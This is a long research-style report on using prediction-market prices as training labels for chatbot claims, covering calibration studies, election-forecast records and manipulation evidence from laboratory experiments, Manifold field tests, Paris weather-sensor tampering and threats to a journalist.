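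The robot raised the average price only when the asset was worth 125 and four of the traders knew its exact value. The average then rose from 234 to 303, while the last price of the period rose from 213 to 237, which wasn't a significant difference. One significant result among nine comparisons could easily be chance, but Veiga and Vorsatz had found something similar in an earlier experiment with fewer informed traders and fewer shares, where the robot raised the last price as well. Some uninformed traders had mistaken the robot's purchases for an insider's and had driven the price even higher. The insiders could do little to lower the price because the rules stopped them from selling shares they didn't own, and an asset worth 125 finished at 213 even without the robot.

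Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, designed an experiment that favored manipulators. Eight traders exchanged an asset worth either 0 or 100, and each received a private clue that was right two times in three. If six of the eight clues pointed to 100, for example, the pooled evidence made that value 94% likely. Other students, called "forecasters", watched the trading and divided a stake between the two outcomes. In most periods of the manipulation session, one manipulator knew the true answer and held a third of all the cash. She earned nothing from trading and was paid only according to how much the forecasters staked on the wrong outcome.

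Without manipulators, average prices had a correlation of 0.69 with the probabilities implied by the pooled clues, or 0.59 when traders had more cash. In the session with manipulators, the correlation was 0.02. Forecasters new to the experiment would have done better ignoring the market, since their stakes had a correlation of −0.51 with the truth. The manipulators made a trading profit in almost 70% of the periods in which they were active, although they had no incentive to. This is a bad sign, because prospective losses are supposed to deter manipulators. However, Deck and colleagues ran only one session of each type, so all the manipulated prices came from the same eight traders and four manipulators.

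The manipulators took part in 57% of trades but placed only 22% of the offers to buy or sell, so the balance between buy and sell offers still pointed toward the truth. The forecasters who earned most relied on that balance and gave little weight to prices. A developer could do the same, at least until manipulators noticed and began placing misleading offers. This method wouldn't work in a market where traders deal only with an automated market maker, because there are no such offers.

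### Why the experiments disagree

Incentives explain part of the disagreement. In the experiment by Hanson, Oprea and Porter, each of the six manipulators paid for their own trading losses, but all of them benefited from a higher median price. Deck and colleagues point out that each would therefore have preferred the others to do the expensive bidding. In their own experiment, manipulators worked alone and lost nothing by trading badly.

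How predictable the manipulator is probably matters too. Hanson, Oprea and Porter's manipulators always wanted a higher price, and everyone knew it. In Deck and colleagues' experiment, the other traders didn't know whether a manipulator was active or which way she would push the price. This fits Hanson and Oprea's model, in which traders can offset only the manipulation they expect. An AI company with a stake in its own model's claims would be fairly predictable, because it would want them to look true. A prankster, or a rival that only wanted to make the training data useless, would be harder to correct for.

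None of these experiments could test the model's other prediction, that manipulation can make prices more accurate by drawing in better information. The experimenters fixed the number of traders and the clues they held, so nobody could investigate further or bring in more money. The results are therefore a poor guide to a busy market on a well-studied question, though a better guide to a market on an obscure claim that few people know anything about.

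### Good prices that people don't trust

In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan began with a market that worked well. It had the same payouts for everyone and a separate contract for each of three possible answers, both of which Corgnet and colleagues found necessary. Eight traders held the kind of clues Plott and Sunder used and traded for two minutes. Four managers then saw the prices and voted on a policy. Each manager gained 400 points if the policy matched the true answer, lost 400 if it was wrong, and gained 100 if the status quo was kept.

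Two of the traders sometimes had an incentive to mislead the managers. When they did, they won 1,000 points if the managers chose a particular wrong policy and lost 400 if the managers chose any other policy except the status quo. In seven of the fourteen sessions, everyone knew in each period whether these manipulators were active. In the other seven, the managers and the remaining traders knew only that there was a 50% chance they were active.

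| | True answer had the highest price | Managers' votes for the highest-priced answer |
|---|---|---|
| No manipulators, and everyone knew | 93% | 89% |
| No manipulators, but people were unsure | 95% | 76% |
| Manipulators, and everyone knew | 75% | 59% |
| Manipulators, but people were unsure | 68% | 58% |

Managers lost points through suspicion alone when there were no manipulators but they couldn't be sure of it. Always voting for the highest-priced answer would have earned them 374 points on average, but their actual votes earned 237, or 37% less. When manipulators were active, following the price would still have earned more than the 100 points managers could have had by ignoring the market and keeping the status quo, but their actual votes earned less than that. They often voted against the highest price, even when it was far above the others.

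A training algorithm wouldn't have this problem, since it applies whatever reward it receives. But the people who decide how much weight to put on prices might have it, as might an auditor who has to defend a finding to a company that says someone rigged the market. Publishing the past accuracy of similar markets might help, and Choo and colleagues suggest testing this.

The table also shows that manipulators can damage a good market even when they pay for their own trading losses. Each trader began a period with cash and contracts worth 250 points in all, while a manipulator stood to gain or lose 1,400 depending on how the managers voted, so trading losses were small by comparison. For a developer, the risk depends on how the subsidy and the other traders' money compare with what a false label is worth to someone outside the market. For example, a market with a $69 subsidy will not deter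 a company whose product launch depends on passing an audit.

Manipulators more often made prices unclear than made them favour a wrong answer, and checking for a clear favourite caught much of the damage. In 28 of the 112 manipulated markets, the highest price was at least four times the second highest, and in 25 of those 28 it belonged to the true answer. A developer could train only on claims where the market clearly favours one answer, but this would discard most of the data. The manipulators in these markets also didn't face such a rule, and manipulators who knew about it would have a reason to push harder.

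### From two-minute markets to a training signal

The students in these experiments typically earned the equivalent of $20 to $40 for a session, traded for two to five minutes at a time, and soon learned the true answer. They didn't have to lock up money for a year or wonder how a judge would interpret the rules. They also knew the exact odds that their clues were right, and because the claims weren't about any real subject, they couldn't all have learned the same mistake from a textbook. In these respects a laboratory market is easier than a market on what a chatbot says about tax law, so it is worrying that even some laboratory markets fail to pool a few simple clues.

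Manipulation may be harder to correct in the laboratory than outside it, because better-informed traders can't join a closed group and its members can't add to their fixed cash. The correlation of 0.02 in Deck and colleagues' experiment shows that a determined manipulator can ruin a market, but not how often this would happen in a market run by a developer.

A developer could test its own market rather than extrapolate from student data. It could mix in claims whose answers it already knows, give its traders different pieces of the evidence, and pay a few of them to mislead the rest. This would measure how well the market pools information and resists manipulation on the kind of claim the developer wants to train on, using the market's own traders and subsidy.

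## How accurate live markets have been, with real and play money

Anyone can check how accurate a live market was by comparing its prices with the outcomes once the claims are settled. Exchanges have settled hundreds of thousands of claims, so there is plenty of data. It is harder to find a fair measure of accuracy, because a price can look very accurate on a claim that was never in doubt.

### The older record

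Organised election betting in the United States is older than scientific polling. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) recounts that the favourite in New York's betting markets won nearly every presidential election between 1884 and 1940, although the bettors were very unrepresentative of the electorate. Crane and Strumpf matched 80 bettors from 1900 to the census. All were men, and 44% were bankers or brokers.

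The Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money exchange at the University of Iowa, began with the 1988 election and caps each trader's investment at $500. In *Prediction market accuracy in the long run* (2008), Berg, Nelson and Rietz compared its prices with 964 polls from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004. They used a contract that pays in proportion to a candidate's share of the vote, so its price can be compared directly with a poll. The price was closer to the result 74% of the time. Advocates still cite this comparison, as in Tangle's *Lessons from the election you could bet on*.

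Comparing Iowa market prices with raw polls isn't quite fair to the polls, because a poll in June measures what people think in June, and early leads tend to shrink. Erikson and Wlezien (2008) corrected the polls for this and found that they then did better than the market prices. Five elections are also too few to show whether prices are calibrated.

Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to either a market or a "prediction poll", where forecasters state probabilities and receive Brier scores, and asked about 261 geopolitical events. Market prices were more accurate than the plain average of the stated probabilities, but less accurate than a weighted average of forecasts from people working in teams. The weighted average favoured recent forecasts and people with good records, and the result was then moved away from 50%.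 The polls had their biggest advantage early in long-running questions.

*Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) also reports that prices from a market maker using Hanson's logarithmic rule were more accurate than prices from an auction in which traders deal only with each other, especially on questions that attracted little trading. Most claims in a chatbot's answers would attract little trading, so this result favours the subsidised market maker. The paper also recommends small groups of proven forecasters, whose advantage held in both markets and polls.

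### What a price of 70 cents has meant

The modern exchanges offer far more data. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, uses 353 million trades on 429,000 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts, up to the end of 2025. For each subject and each length of time before the market closes, Le fits the equation

logit(chance the claim is true) = *a* + *b* × logit(price),

where logit(*x*) is ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)). If *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, the prices are calibrated. A slope *b* above 1 means that prices sit too close to 50%, so favourites win more often than their prices imply and longshots win less often. A slope below 1 means that prices are too extreme.

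Here is what a 70-cent price on Kalshi has meant according to Le's slopes, leaving out the intercept *a*:

| Subject | 3–6 hours before closing | 1–2 days | 2–7 days | Over a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 75% | 78% | 83% | 81% |
| Sports | 68% | 71% | 71% | 81% |
| Cryptocurrency | 71% | 74% | 72% | 76% |
| Finance | 71% | 67% | 71% | 73% |
| Weather | 65% | 69% | 73% | 76% |
| Entertainment | 70% | 67% | 71% | 69% |

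Sports prices are about right unless the event is at least some weeks away. Political prices are too close to 50% at almost every horizon, and they were also too close to 50% on Polymarket, with an average slope of 1.45. Weather prices in the last few hours are too far from 50%. The pattern held when Le estimated calibration curves without assuming this equation. A price of 75 cents corresponded to a probability of about 89% in politics and 69% in weather. Prices usually err most toward 50% on distant claims, probably in part because traders dislike tying up money for months.

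A developer could correct for this before using prices as rewards by replacing a price *p* with *p*^*b* / (*p*^*b* + (1 − *p*)^*b*). But contracts on the same event tend to succeed or fail together, and after accounting for that, Le finds that about half of the variation between slopes is noise. It is also unknown whether the slopes will hold in later years. One modest correction for all political claims is therefore probably safer than a separate one for every cell of the table.

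Le excludes trades below 5 cents or above 95 cents, and contracts with fewer than ten trades. These exclusions make sense in a study of calibration, but they remove the cases a developer would meet most often. Most sentences in a chatbot's answer are probably more than 95% likely to be true, and a market on one of them might never get ten trades.

*The Price is (Almost) Right* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis on 188,509 Polymarket markets, also finds that prices are too close to 50% in every subject. Its overall slope is milder, at 1.112, so a price of 70 cents corresponds to a probability of about 72%. The thesis also reports a skill score, the percentage by which prices reduce the Brier score compared with a simple baseline, normally the base rate. The skill score is about 40% overall, 56.5% in politics and 26.4% in sports.

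Politics is the worst subject in Le's table and the best in the thesis. Both can be true because political prices separate the claims that come true from those that don't, but are too close to 50%. Sports prices are well calibrated, but many are near 50% because many games are close to even. For training, I would treat the political prices' underconfidence as the smaller problem, because a formula can correct it but can't add information that the traders never had.

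It isn't clear why political prices are too close to 50%. Le suggests that partisans on both sides bet heavily and cancel each other out. On Kalshi, the slope in political markets rises from 1.19 for trades of a single contract to 1.74 for trades of more than 100, although this pattern isn't reliable on Polymarket. Crane and Strumpf used anonymised Kalshi records that link trades to traders, which Le didn't have, and these fit the partisan explanation badly. Traders with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume in the 2024 election markets, and the direction of their bets had no relation to how their home zip codes voted. But a home zip code is a crude guide to someone's politics, so this doesn't rule out the partisan explanation. Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, where traders with limited budgets underreact to evidence, would produce prices too close to 50% even without partisans.

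### Scores that look better than they are

In August 2026 Kalshi published a study of 2.3 million bets on its exchange, conducted by its own researchers using publicly available data. *Kalshi banks on its predictions' accuracy* (Hoffman, 2026) reports that the Brier score was 0.02 just before markets closed and about 0.09 three months earlier. Even if these figures are right, a score of 0.02 is much less impressive than it sounds.

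The first problem is timing, because the answer is often nearly public by the time a market closes. A developer would usually want the price from the day the model made its statement, which could be months earlier, so 0.09 is the more useful figure. The two figures may also cover different sets of claims, since a market that opens a week before a football game has no price from three months before it.

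Easy questions also lower the score. Suppose an exchange lists five contracts on the US Federal Reserve's next interest rate decision, and the Fed leaves rates unchanged.

| Contract | Price | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.76 | 0.0576 |
| Small cut | 0.20 | 0.0400 |
| Large cut | 0.02 | 0.0004 |
| Small rise | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Large rise | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Average | | 0.0196 |

The prices in this invented example left real doubt about the only serious question, yet the average rounds to 0.02. Five more contracts on absurd outcomes, priced near zero, would lower it to about 0.01 without adding any information.

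The exchange also picks claims that people want to bet on and that an official source will settle, which are a poor sample of what a chatbot says about medicine or history. Kalshi's study found that accuracy was best for elections and economic indicators and weaker for sports and "mentions" markets, where people bet on which words President Trump will say. Hoffman notes that the accurate markets are also the hardest to manipulate. That may be a coincidence, since a close game is hard to predict even when nobody cheats.

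The same problem affects comparisons between forecasters who answered different questions. Hoffman compares Kalshi's scores with those of "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, and calls them on par. Unless both answered the same questions on the same days, the similarity could come entirely from the choice of questions.

Comparisons with another forecast of the same thing are more informative. Before the Federal Reserve's meeting in late July 2026, the futures market put the chance that it would leave interest rates unchanged at about two thirds, and Kalshi put it as much as ten points higher. The Fed left them unchanged. That was a single decision, but Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026) have a longer series. According to Crane and Strumpf's summary, they found that Kalshi's markets predicted inflation and unemployment figures at least as accurately as the consensus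 in Bloomberg's survey of economists. This is better evidence than the 0.02, because professionals had strong reasons to get the same numbers right. However, scheduled figures from a government agency are about the most favourable kind of claim for a prediction market.

### The dispute over the 2024 election

The sharpest criticism of the exchanges comes from *Prediction Markets?*, in which Clinton and Huang of Vanderbilt University examined more than 2,500 political markets over the last five weeks of the 2024 US presidential campaign. On the eve of the election, 93% of the markets on PredictIt, a small exchange that limited each trader to $850 per contract, "correctly predicted outcomes better than chance". The figure was 78% for Kalshi and 67% for Polymarket, by far the largest of the three.

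DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?* reports the researchers' explanation that Polymarket's nearly unlimited stakes attract aggressive speculators who can move a price on their own. The article also quotes Jack Such, who handles media relations for Kalshi, as replying that the study "completely misunderstands prediction markets". He argued that the right test is calibration, and that Kalshi is "almost perfectly accurate" by that measure.

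Such has a point about the percentages. If they count how often the market leaned the right way, as the wording suggests, they depend heavily on the questions. If one exchange listed only close races, with every favourite at 67 cents, and another listed only safe ones, with every favourite at 93 cents, perfect calibration would make the first right 67% of the time and the second 93%. Clinton and Huang's figures could in principle come from exchanges with equally good prices. According to DL News, they also used Brier scores and a logarithmic score, but these depend on the difficulty of the questions too.

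Calibration isn't a sufficient measure of accuracy, since a forecaster who only repeats the base rate can be well calibrated. Kalshi also doesn't clearly meet its own standard of calibration. Le's calibration slopes for its political markets range from 0.93 to 1.83, where 1 would be perfect.

Clinton told DL News that accuracy wasn't really the point of the paper. Identical contracts had different prices on different exchanges, and the daily changes in those prices were largely unrelated. If the same contract costs 55 cents on one exchange and 62 on another, at least one price is wrong. In 58% of Polymarket's national presidential markets, a price rise one day tended to reverse the next. Opportunities to profit from price gaps between exchanges peaked in the final two weeks, when traders had the most information. These findings don't depend on how one defines accuracy, and Kalshi's objection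 doesn't refute them.

One example of irrational pricing, from DL News, is weaker than the others. The prices of "Democrats win by 6 to 7%" and "Republicans win by 6 to 7%" sometimes rose or fell together, but news that made a very close result less likely could sensibly raise both.

How much these errors matter to a developer depends on their size. If two exchanges disagree by ten points and the true probability lies halfway between them, each price is only five points off and is still a useful label for training. Averaging prices over several days and exchanges would also remove some of the noise, because much of the daily movement reverses itself or appears on only one exchange.

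Crane and Strumpf judge the markets much more favourably on the same election. They scored eight forecasters daily on the national race, with lower scores being better. The four markets without tight limits on stakes scored between 0.166 and 0.185, PredictIt scored 0.219, and the three leading poll-based models scored between 0.241 and 0.252. PredictIt did worse than the larger markets, which reverses Clinton and Huang's order. In all seven battleground states, Kalshi also beat the models that published state forecasts. Kalshi supplied the trading data for the study, though the prices and forecasts were public.

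These scores rest on very few independent events. A steady forecast of 57 to 59% for Trump would score about the same as the uncapped markets, and a steady 50 or 51% about the same as the models. Because Trump won, the higher forecast scored better on every day measured. He also won all seven battleground states, but those results weren't independent, since a polling error that favours one candidate in Wisconsin usually favours the same candidate in Michigan. Saiegh, in *Forecasting the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election*, faults the prediction markets for overestimating Trump's chances and finds that stock-index option prices gave a better probability, but one election can't show whether the markets' probabilities were too high.

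The exception in Crane and Strumpf's results was a set of markets on 24 individual House districts, which Kalshi opened six days before the election. These markets drew less than $250,000 in total trading, an average of at most about $10,400 each. They scored 0.241, barely better than giving every candidate a 50% chance, while FiveThirtyEight's poll-based model scored 0.192. Trading volume isn't the same as subsidy, but the district markets deserve more attention than the rest because a market with a $69 subsidy would be more like them than like the presidential market.

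### The November 2026 midterms

A few days before the 2026 midterms, Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026) quoted a Wall Street Journal article about surprises in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin. Surprises alone prove little, since about one in ten claims priced at 10% should come true if the prices are accurate. In the midterms, according to Williams's *Prediction markets vs. polls* (2026), the markets did better than late polls at identifying the winners of several key races. Polymarket gave the Democrats a 94.5% chance of winning the House and a 76% chance of winning the Senate. Kalshi was within a point of those prices, and the Democrats won both chambers.

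Some forecasters did better than the markets. Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, scores his own model, which gave the Democrats a 98% chance of winning the House and a 79% chance of winning the Senate. Another poll-based model, Silver Bulletin, gave them 96% and 82%. Several other models trailed the markets, including The Economist's, which called the Senate a toss-up. Morris also reports that his forecast for control of Congress beat Kalshi's in both chambers on all 95 days from the start of August. Those 95 daily comparisons cover only two outcomes, though, and his model was more confident than the markets in the Democrats, who won.

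Individual races give a slightly larger sample. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, scored them against Polymarket on 16 races in *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), using prices from the day before the election. The superforecasters got 0.086 and Polymarket got 0.101, assuming the Democrat won in Alaska, which was still undecided. If she lost, the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130. About 0.006 of the 0.015 gap came from Iowa, where the superforecasters gave the Democratic winner a 52% chance and Polymarket gave him 43%. The superforecasters also gained on Polymarket in Kansas, Ohio, Michigan and South Carolina, where Democrats won too.

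The markets were more accurate than the poll-based models in 2024, when the Republicans won and the markets had been more favourable to them. In 2026 the Democrats won, and the markets were less accurate than the forecasters who had been more favourable to the Democrats. Two elections are too few to show whether the markets lean to one side. Crane and Strumpf cite Eric Zitzewitz's study of betting returns from 1880 to 2025, which found no lasting overpricing of left-leaning or right-leaning candidates.

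The superforecasters' advantage has some support beyond elections. Advisor Perspectives (2026) describes a study, *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, in which their teams had better Brier scores than Polymarket's prices. Together with Atanasov and colleagues' experiment, this suggests that market prices are strong forecasts but probably not the best a developer could buy. A developer with a limited number of claims might get better labels by paying a small, proven team to state probabilities than by opening a market on each claim.

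### Whether the money has to be real

Play money would be much cheaper for a developer and would avoid most of the legal trouble of running a betting exchange. In the classic test, Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004, *Prediction Markets*) compared TradeSports, where people bet cash, with NewsFutures, where they bet points, on American football games in the 2003–2004 season. The two markets performed equally well, and both did very well compared with individual forecasters. The lead author worked for NewsFutures, but the comparison was fair in the most important respect because both markets priced the same games.

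Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggest that two effects cancelled out. Real money gives traders a stronger reason to look for information. Play-money markets may combine that information better, because traders can only become rich in points by having been right before, whereas they can bring wealth from any source to a cash market.

Football is an easy test for play money, however, because injury reports and bookmakers' odds are public, and a trader with nothing at stake could do well by following them. In *Statistical tests of real-money versus play-money prediction markets*, Rosenbloom and Notz (2006) found that real-money markets were significantly more accurate than play-money markets on non-sports events.

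There is less recent evidence than one would expect after twenty years. Asterisk's *Prediction Markets Have an Elections Problem* reports that FiveThirtyEight's model beat both the play-money site Manifold and the real-money markets Polymarket and PredictIt in the 2022 midterms. Hypermind (2026), a play-money market, reports that its prices had a Brier score 45.6% lower than chance and that it is "essentially at parity" with Polymarket and Kalshi. The comparison is the company's own, and it matched the scoring method but not the questions. Hypermind also tested whether its questions were easy, and found that always betting on the status quo would have done worse than chance on its yes/no markets.

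A proper comparison would score prices on the same claims, with the same rules, over the same days. Manifund's *Comparing forecasting platform accuracy* describes a project whose researchers had matched 43 questions across Polymarket, Metaculus and Manifold, but were still correcting errors in the data and had no results to report. Brier.fyi, a site run by a developer called wasabipesto, tracks the accuracy of Kalshi, Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket. It is useful for following each platform's record, but overall scores depend on how difficult the questions were as well as how good the traders were.

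Equal accuracy on matched questions wouldn't show that play money works as well as real money for judging a chatbot's claims. If Polymarket already has a price for a claim, a Manifold user can look it up and bet accordingly, so the play-money price will be about as accurate as the cash price it copies. A chatbot's claim about tax law will have no existing price to copy, so someone has to read the statute, and play money may not be enough to motivate them.

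## Manipulation of live markets: field experiments and recorded cases

A market with a good average record can still be unreliable on a claim that somebody wants to manipulate. They can trade to push the price, or they can change the fact that settles the bet or the record of that fact. News reports often add a third abuse, trading on secret knowledge, but this usually moves the price toward the truth and causes other kinds of harm.

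### Pushing prices at random

The effect of a single manipulation is hard to judge because nobody knows where the price would have gone without it. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, got around this by randomly assigning 817 yes/no markets on Manifold to three groups between December 2023 and April 2024. They bought "Yes" in one group until the price rose by five percentage points, bought "No" in another until it fell by five, and left the third alone. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

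The markets covered politics, wars, AI, sport and the economy. Each had at least ten traders, was at least a week old and had at least a month to run. At the time, Manifold's users could turn its play money, mana, into donations to charity at 100 mana to the dollar. Rasooly and Rozzi skipped any market that would have cost more than 200 mana to move, so no manipulation cost more than $2.

Immediately after the $2 bets, prices in the "Yes" group were 10 points higher than in the "No" group. The gap was about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60, so on average other traders had reversed less than half of the bets' effect in two months. The 60-day estimate is rough, with a plausible range of about 3 to 8 points, but it is clearly above zero.

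Some markets recovered better than others:

| Type of market | Gap after a week | Gap in the other markets |
|---|---|---|
| Same question also on Metaculus | 5.3 points | 7.7 points |
| Some trading in the previous 24 hours | 4.9 points | 8.1 points |
| More traders than the median | 6.7 points | 8.3 points |
| More comments than the median | 6.9 points | 8.4 points |

All four differences are in the expected direction, but only the one for recent trading is significant at the 5% level. In the quarter of markets with the most traders, 37% of the gap closed within a week, compared with 25% overall.

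Much of the persistence probably comes from a lack of trading. Rasooly and Rozzi mention in their plan for a follow-up experiment that only 104 of the markets they had manipulated had any trades in the day before. They must have manipulated about 545, so roughly four in five had been idle. A price can't recover if nobody trades, and most markets on a chatbot's claims would probably be just as inactive.

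But the gap also lasted in busy markets, so neglect can't be the whole explanation. Rasooly and Rozzi give two further reasons and illustrate them with a simulation. The first is that traders are cautious. In the simulation, eleven cautious traders hold beliefs spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and an outsider pushes the price from 0.50 to 0.55. The traders respond by buying more "No" or selling "Yes", but none of them wants to risk much on a five-point difference, so the price recovers by only about 40%. Adding traders makes the recovery faster and more complete. The second reason is that people learn from prices. If traders partly adopt the market's price as their own opinion, they see less to correct, and if they adopt it completely, the price never recovers.

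This would explain why markets duplicated on Metaculus did better, since traders in those markets could compare the price with an outside forecast. A developer might get the same benefit by posting an independent forecast next to each price. But this might not work, because Rasooly and Rozzi didn't randomly choose which questions appeared on Metaculus, and those questions may have differed in other ways.

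Traders in the Manifold experiment had no warning of manipulation and no obvious reason to suspect it, so the experiment didn't test whether traders who expect manipulation can offset it, as some did in the laboratory. It also measured whether prices returned to where they would have been without the manipulation, not whether they became less accurate. The loss of accuracy was probably tiny, because an error of 2.8 points, half of the 60-day gap, adds about 0.0008 to the expected Brier score of an otherwise correct price.

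Rasooly and Rozzi think their results understate what a determined manipulator could do, because they placed only one bet in each market, always of the same size. They also suspect that a very large bet would fail because it wouldn't look believable. If so, small bets would be the better strategy, but nobody has run the experiment with different sizes.

### Whether cash makes traders more alert

In September 2024 Manifold announced markets in a second currency, which users could exchange for US dollars at about one to one. Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 of these markets. This time they pushed prices up or down by four points and had no control group. They spent $15.72 per market on average and $1,729 in all.

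The gap started at 8 points and shrank substantially over six days, but on every day prices were still higher in the markets Rasooly and Rozzi had pushed up. Manifold then shut down the cash markets on the day the experiment was due to end. Prices seemed to recover faster than in the main experiment, but the cash markets were also busier. Among markets with some trading in the previous day, 43% of the gap closed in the cash markets and 51% in the play-money ones. The samples are small, but they show no sign that cash made traders more vigilant.

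The experiment also doesn't show what would happen in a market worth millions. Prices should recover better with more traders, as they did on Manifold. But Rasooly and Rozzi's model predicts that a manipulated price change of a given size would last longer in a market with a lot of money in it, because reversing the change would take more money and because other traders would take such an expensive bet as a sign that the buyer knew something.

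### Racetracks and elections

An earlier field experiment had the opposite result. As Rasooly and Rozzi recount, the economist Colin Camerer (1998) placed bets on randomly chosen horses at racetracks and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. Any effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes.

The cancellation explains some of the difference. At these racetracks, stakes went into a common pool and the odds on a horse depended on its share of the money, so cancelling a bet directly removed most of its effect on the odds. Camerer's result shows that a temporary distortion has no lasting effect, but it is weak evidence about bets that stay in the market, as Rasooly and Rozzi's did.

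Racetrack bettors were also more likely to notice a strange price than people trading on claims would be. They were paying attention because the race was about to start, and they probably agreed roughly on what the odds should be because they had seen many similar races. In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, a price is much harder to move when traders agree beforehand. A claim about tax law or the effects of a drug has no start time to focus traders' attention, and the few people who trade on it may not have priced anything like it before.

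The older evidence from elections is harder to interpret. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf studied attempts to manipulate American election betting in the early twentieth century, when politicians sometimes bet on themselves to look like likely winners. Hansen, Schmidt and Strobel examined an attempt to manipulate markets for the 1999 Berlin state election, and Rothschild and Sethi examined an apparent attempt during the 2012 US presidential campaign. Rasooly and Rozzi point out that these cases show people try to manipulate markets, but that it is hard to tell whether they succeeded because we don't know what the price would otherwise have been.

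Rhode and Strumpf also ran an experiment on the Iowa Electronic Markets during the 2000 presidential race, but its 15 bets in two related markets were too few to detect a modest effect that lasts for weeks. Wolfers and Zitzewitz concluded in a 2004 review that manipulation had little "discernible effect on prices, except during a short transition phase". That may still be right for presidential elections, which thousands of people watch closely, but a later test of hundreds of small markets makes it a poor assumption for them.

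### Prices that become news

A politician who bet on himself wanted voters to hear about the odds. A manipulator today has a bigger audience, because exchanges have agreements to supply prices to news organisations including the *Wall Street Journal*, CNN and Fox. In *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) studied which price movements reach the news and how much money is behind them.

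Researchers compared 173.7 million Polymarket trades from 2024 and 2025 with 6,990 news articles that mentioned prediction markets. They found 44,976 jumps in the trading data, defining a jump as a move of at least five points accompanied by unusually one-sided buying or selling. They also found 918 sentences in the articles that quoted odds from a market they could identify. Journalists writing about a market's subject quoted its odds about a third more often in the days after a jump than in that market's ordinary weeks.

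This doesn't show that journalists fell for manipulation, or even that the jumps caused the coverage. A resignation or an injury can move a price and also produce news stories, and Ibrahim and Zaki did not try to work out why anyone traded. The size of the jump also mattered less than how heavily people already traded the market.

Their cost estimates are more useful here. They measured how much net buying or selling normally accompanies a five-point price move and compared it with how often journalists quoted a market within a week of a jump.

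| Markets by earlier trading volume | Money behind a five-point move | Jumps quoted within a week |
|---|---|---|
| Least prominent fifth | $5,171 | 0.55% |
| Most prominent fifth | $56,927 | 6.93% |

Dividing the cost of moving a price by the chance that the price is quoted gives between $0.7 million and $1.0 million in each fifth of the markets. Obscure prices are cheap to move but rarely quoted. Ibrahim and Zaki therefore think the main danger is in the few prominent markets that newsrooms already follow, where a campaign or a government could easily afford the cost. They add that the true cost is lower, since a manipulator who buys contracts can sell them later.

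Obscure markets would lose the protection of being ignored if their prices were used for training. A journalist quotes a handful of prices, but a training program might use the price of every claim in its data, including claims nobody else looks at. The relevant figure would then be $5,171, or $2 on a site like Manifold, instead of $1 million. Ibrahim and Zaki also note that an article usually is not updated when the price moves back. A label saved while the price was distorted would have the same problem, unless the developer collected several prices over time.

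### A thermometer in Paris

Someone who can change the data used to settle a bet doesn't need to fool other traders. Polymarket used to settle bets on the daily high temperature in Paris with readings from a weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport. On the evening of April 15, 2026, the temperature there jumped from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes while humidity fell sharply, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). The station had recorded a similar jump on April 6. Bets for the two days totaled about $1.4 million, and each day drew more than twice the usual amount for April.

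Météo-France, the national weather service, inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police about tampering. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that, according to the analytics firm Bubblemaps, no other station in the area recorded the April 15 spike. Weather enthusiasts suspected that someone had used a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, by Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, reports that users won about $14,000 on the first spike and $20,000 on the second, but that nobody had confirmed the cause.

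NPR reports that one trader staked $119 on an April 15 bet, made a profit of $21,398, and deleted the account after meteorologists ruled out a natural cause for the high reading. That works out to a little over half a cent for each contract that paid $1, so the market had put the chance of such a high reading at about 0.5%. If someone did heat the sensor, the market was right about the weather but did not predict the thermometer reading.

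The case shows that two training signals can score the same forecast very differently. Suppose a model had also given 0.5% to the claim that the temperature would rise above 18°C. A developer would have given this sensible forecast a nearly perfect score if the model was rewarded for matching the earlier market price, but a penalty of 0.99, almost the worst possible, if it was rewarded for matching the official outcome.

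On April 19 Polymarket began using a station at Le Bourget airport instead, which Insurance Journal confirmed from the exchange's website. The market still depended on a single station that someone could tamper with. The median reading from several stations would have been a stronger fix, because the tamperer would have had to heat most of them. That fix isn't available for the many claims that have only one record.

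### A reporter under threat

On March 10, 2026, an Iranian missile came down in a forest near the Israeli city of Beit Shemesh and injured nobody. Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of the Times of Israel, reported the impact in a short blog post. He didn't know that Polymarket had a contract on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. The contract's rules excluded missiles that Israel intercepted, even if they landed and caused damage, so "No" bettors could still win if the explosion came from debris.

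*Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill* (Fabian, 2026) describes what followed. Strangers wrote to Fabian, politely at first, asking him to change "missile" to "fragments". Someone circulated a forged email in which he appeared to agree. An acquaintance of another journalist offered that journalist a share of the winnings for persuading Fabian. Then a man calling himself Haim sent Fabian death threats, mentioned his parents and siblings, and warned that if the bettors lost $900,000 they would spend at least as much to "finish" him. Fabian refused to change the story and went to the police. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved.

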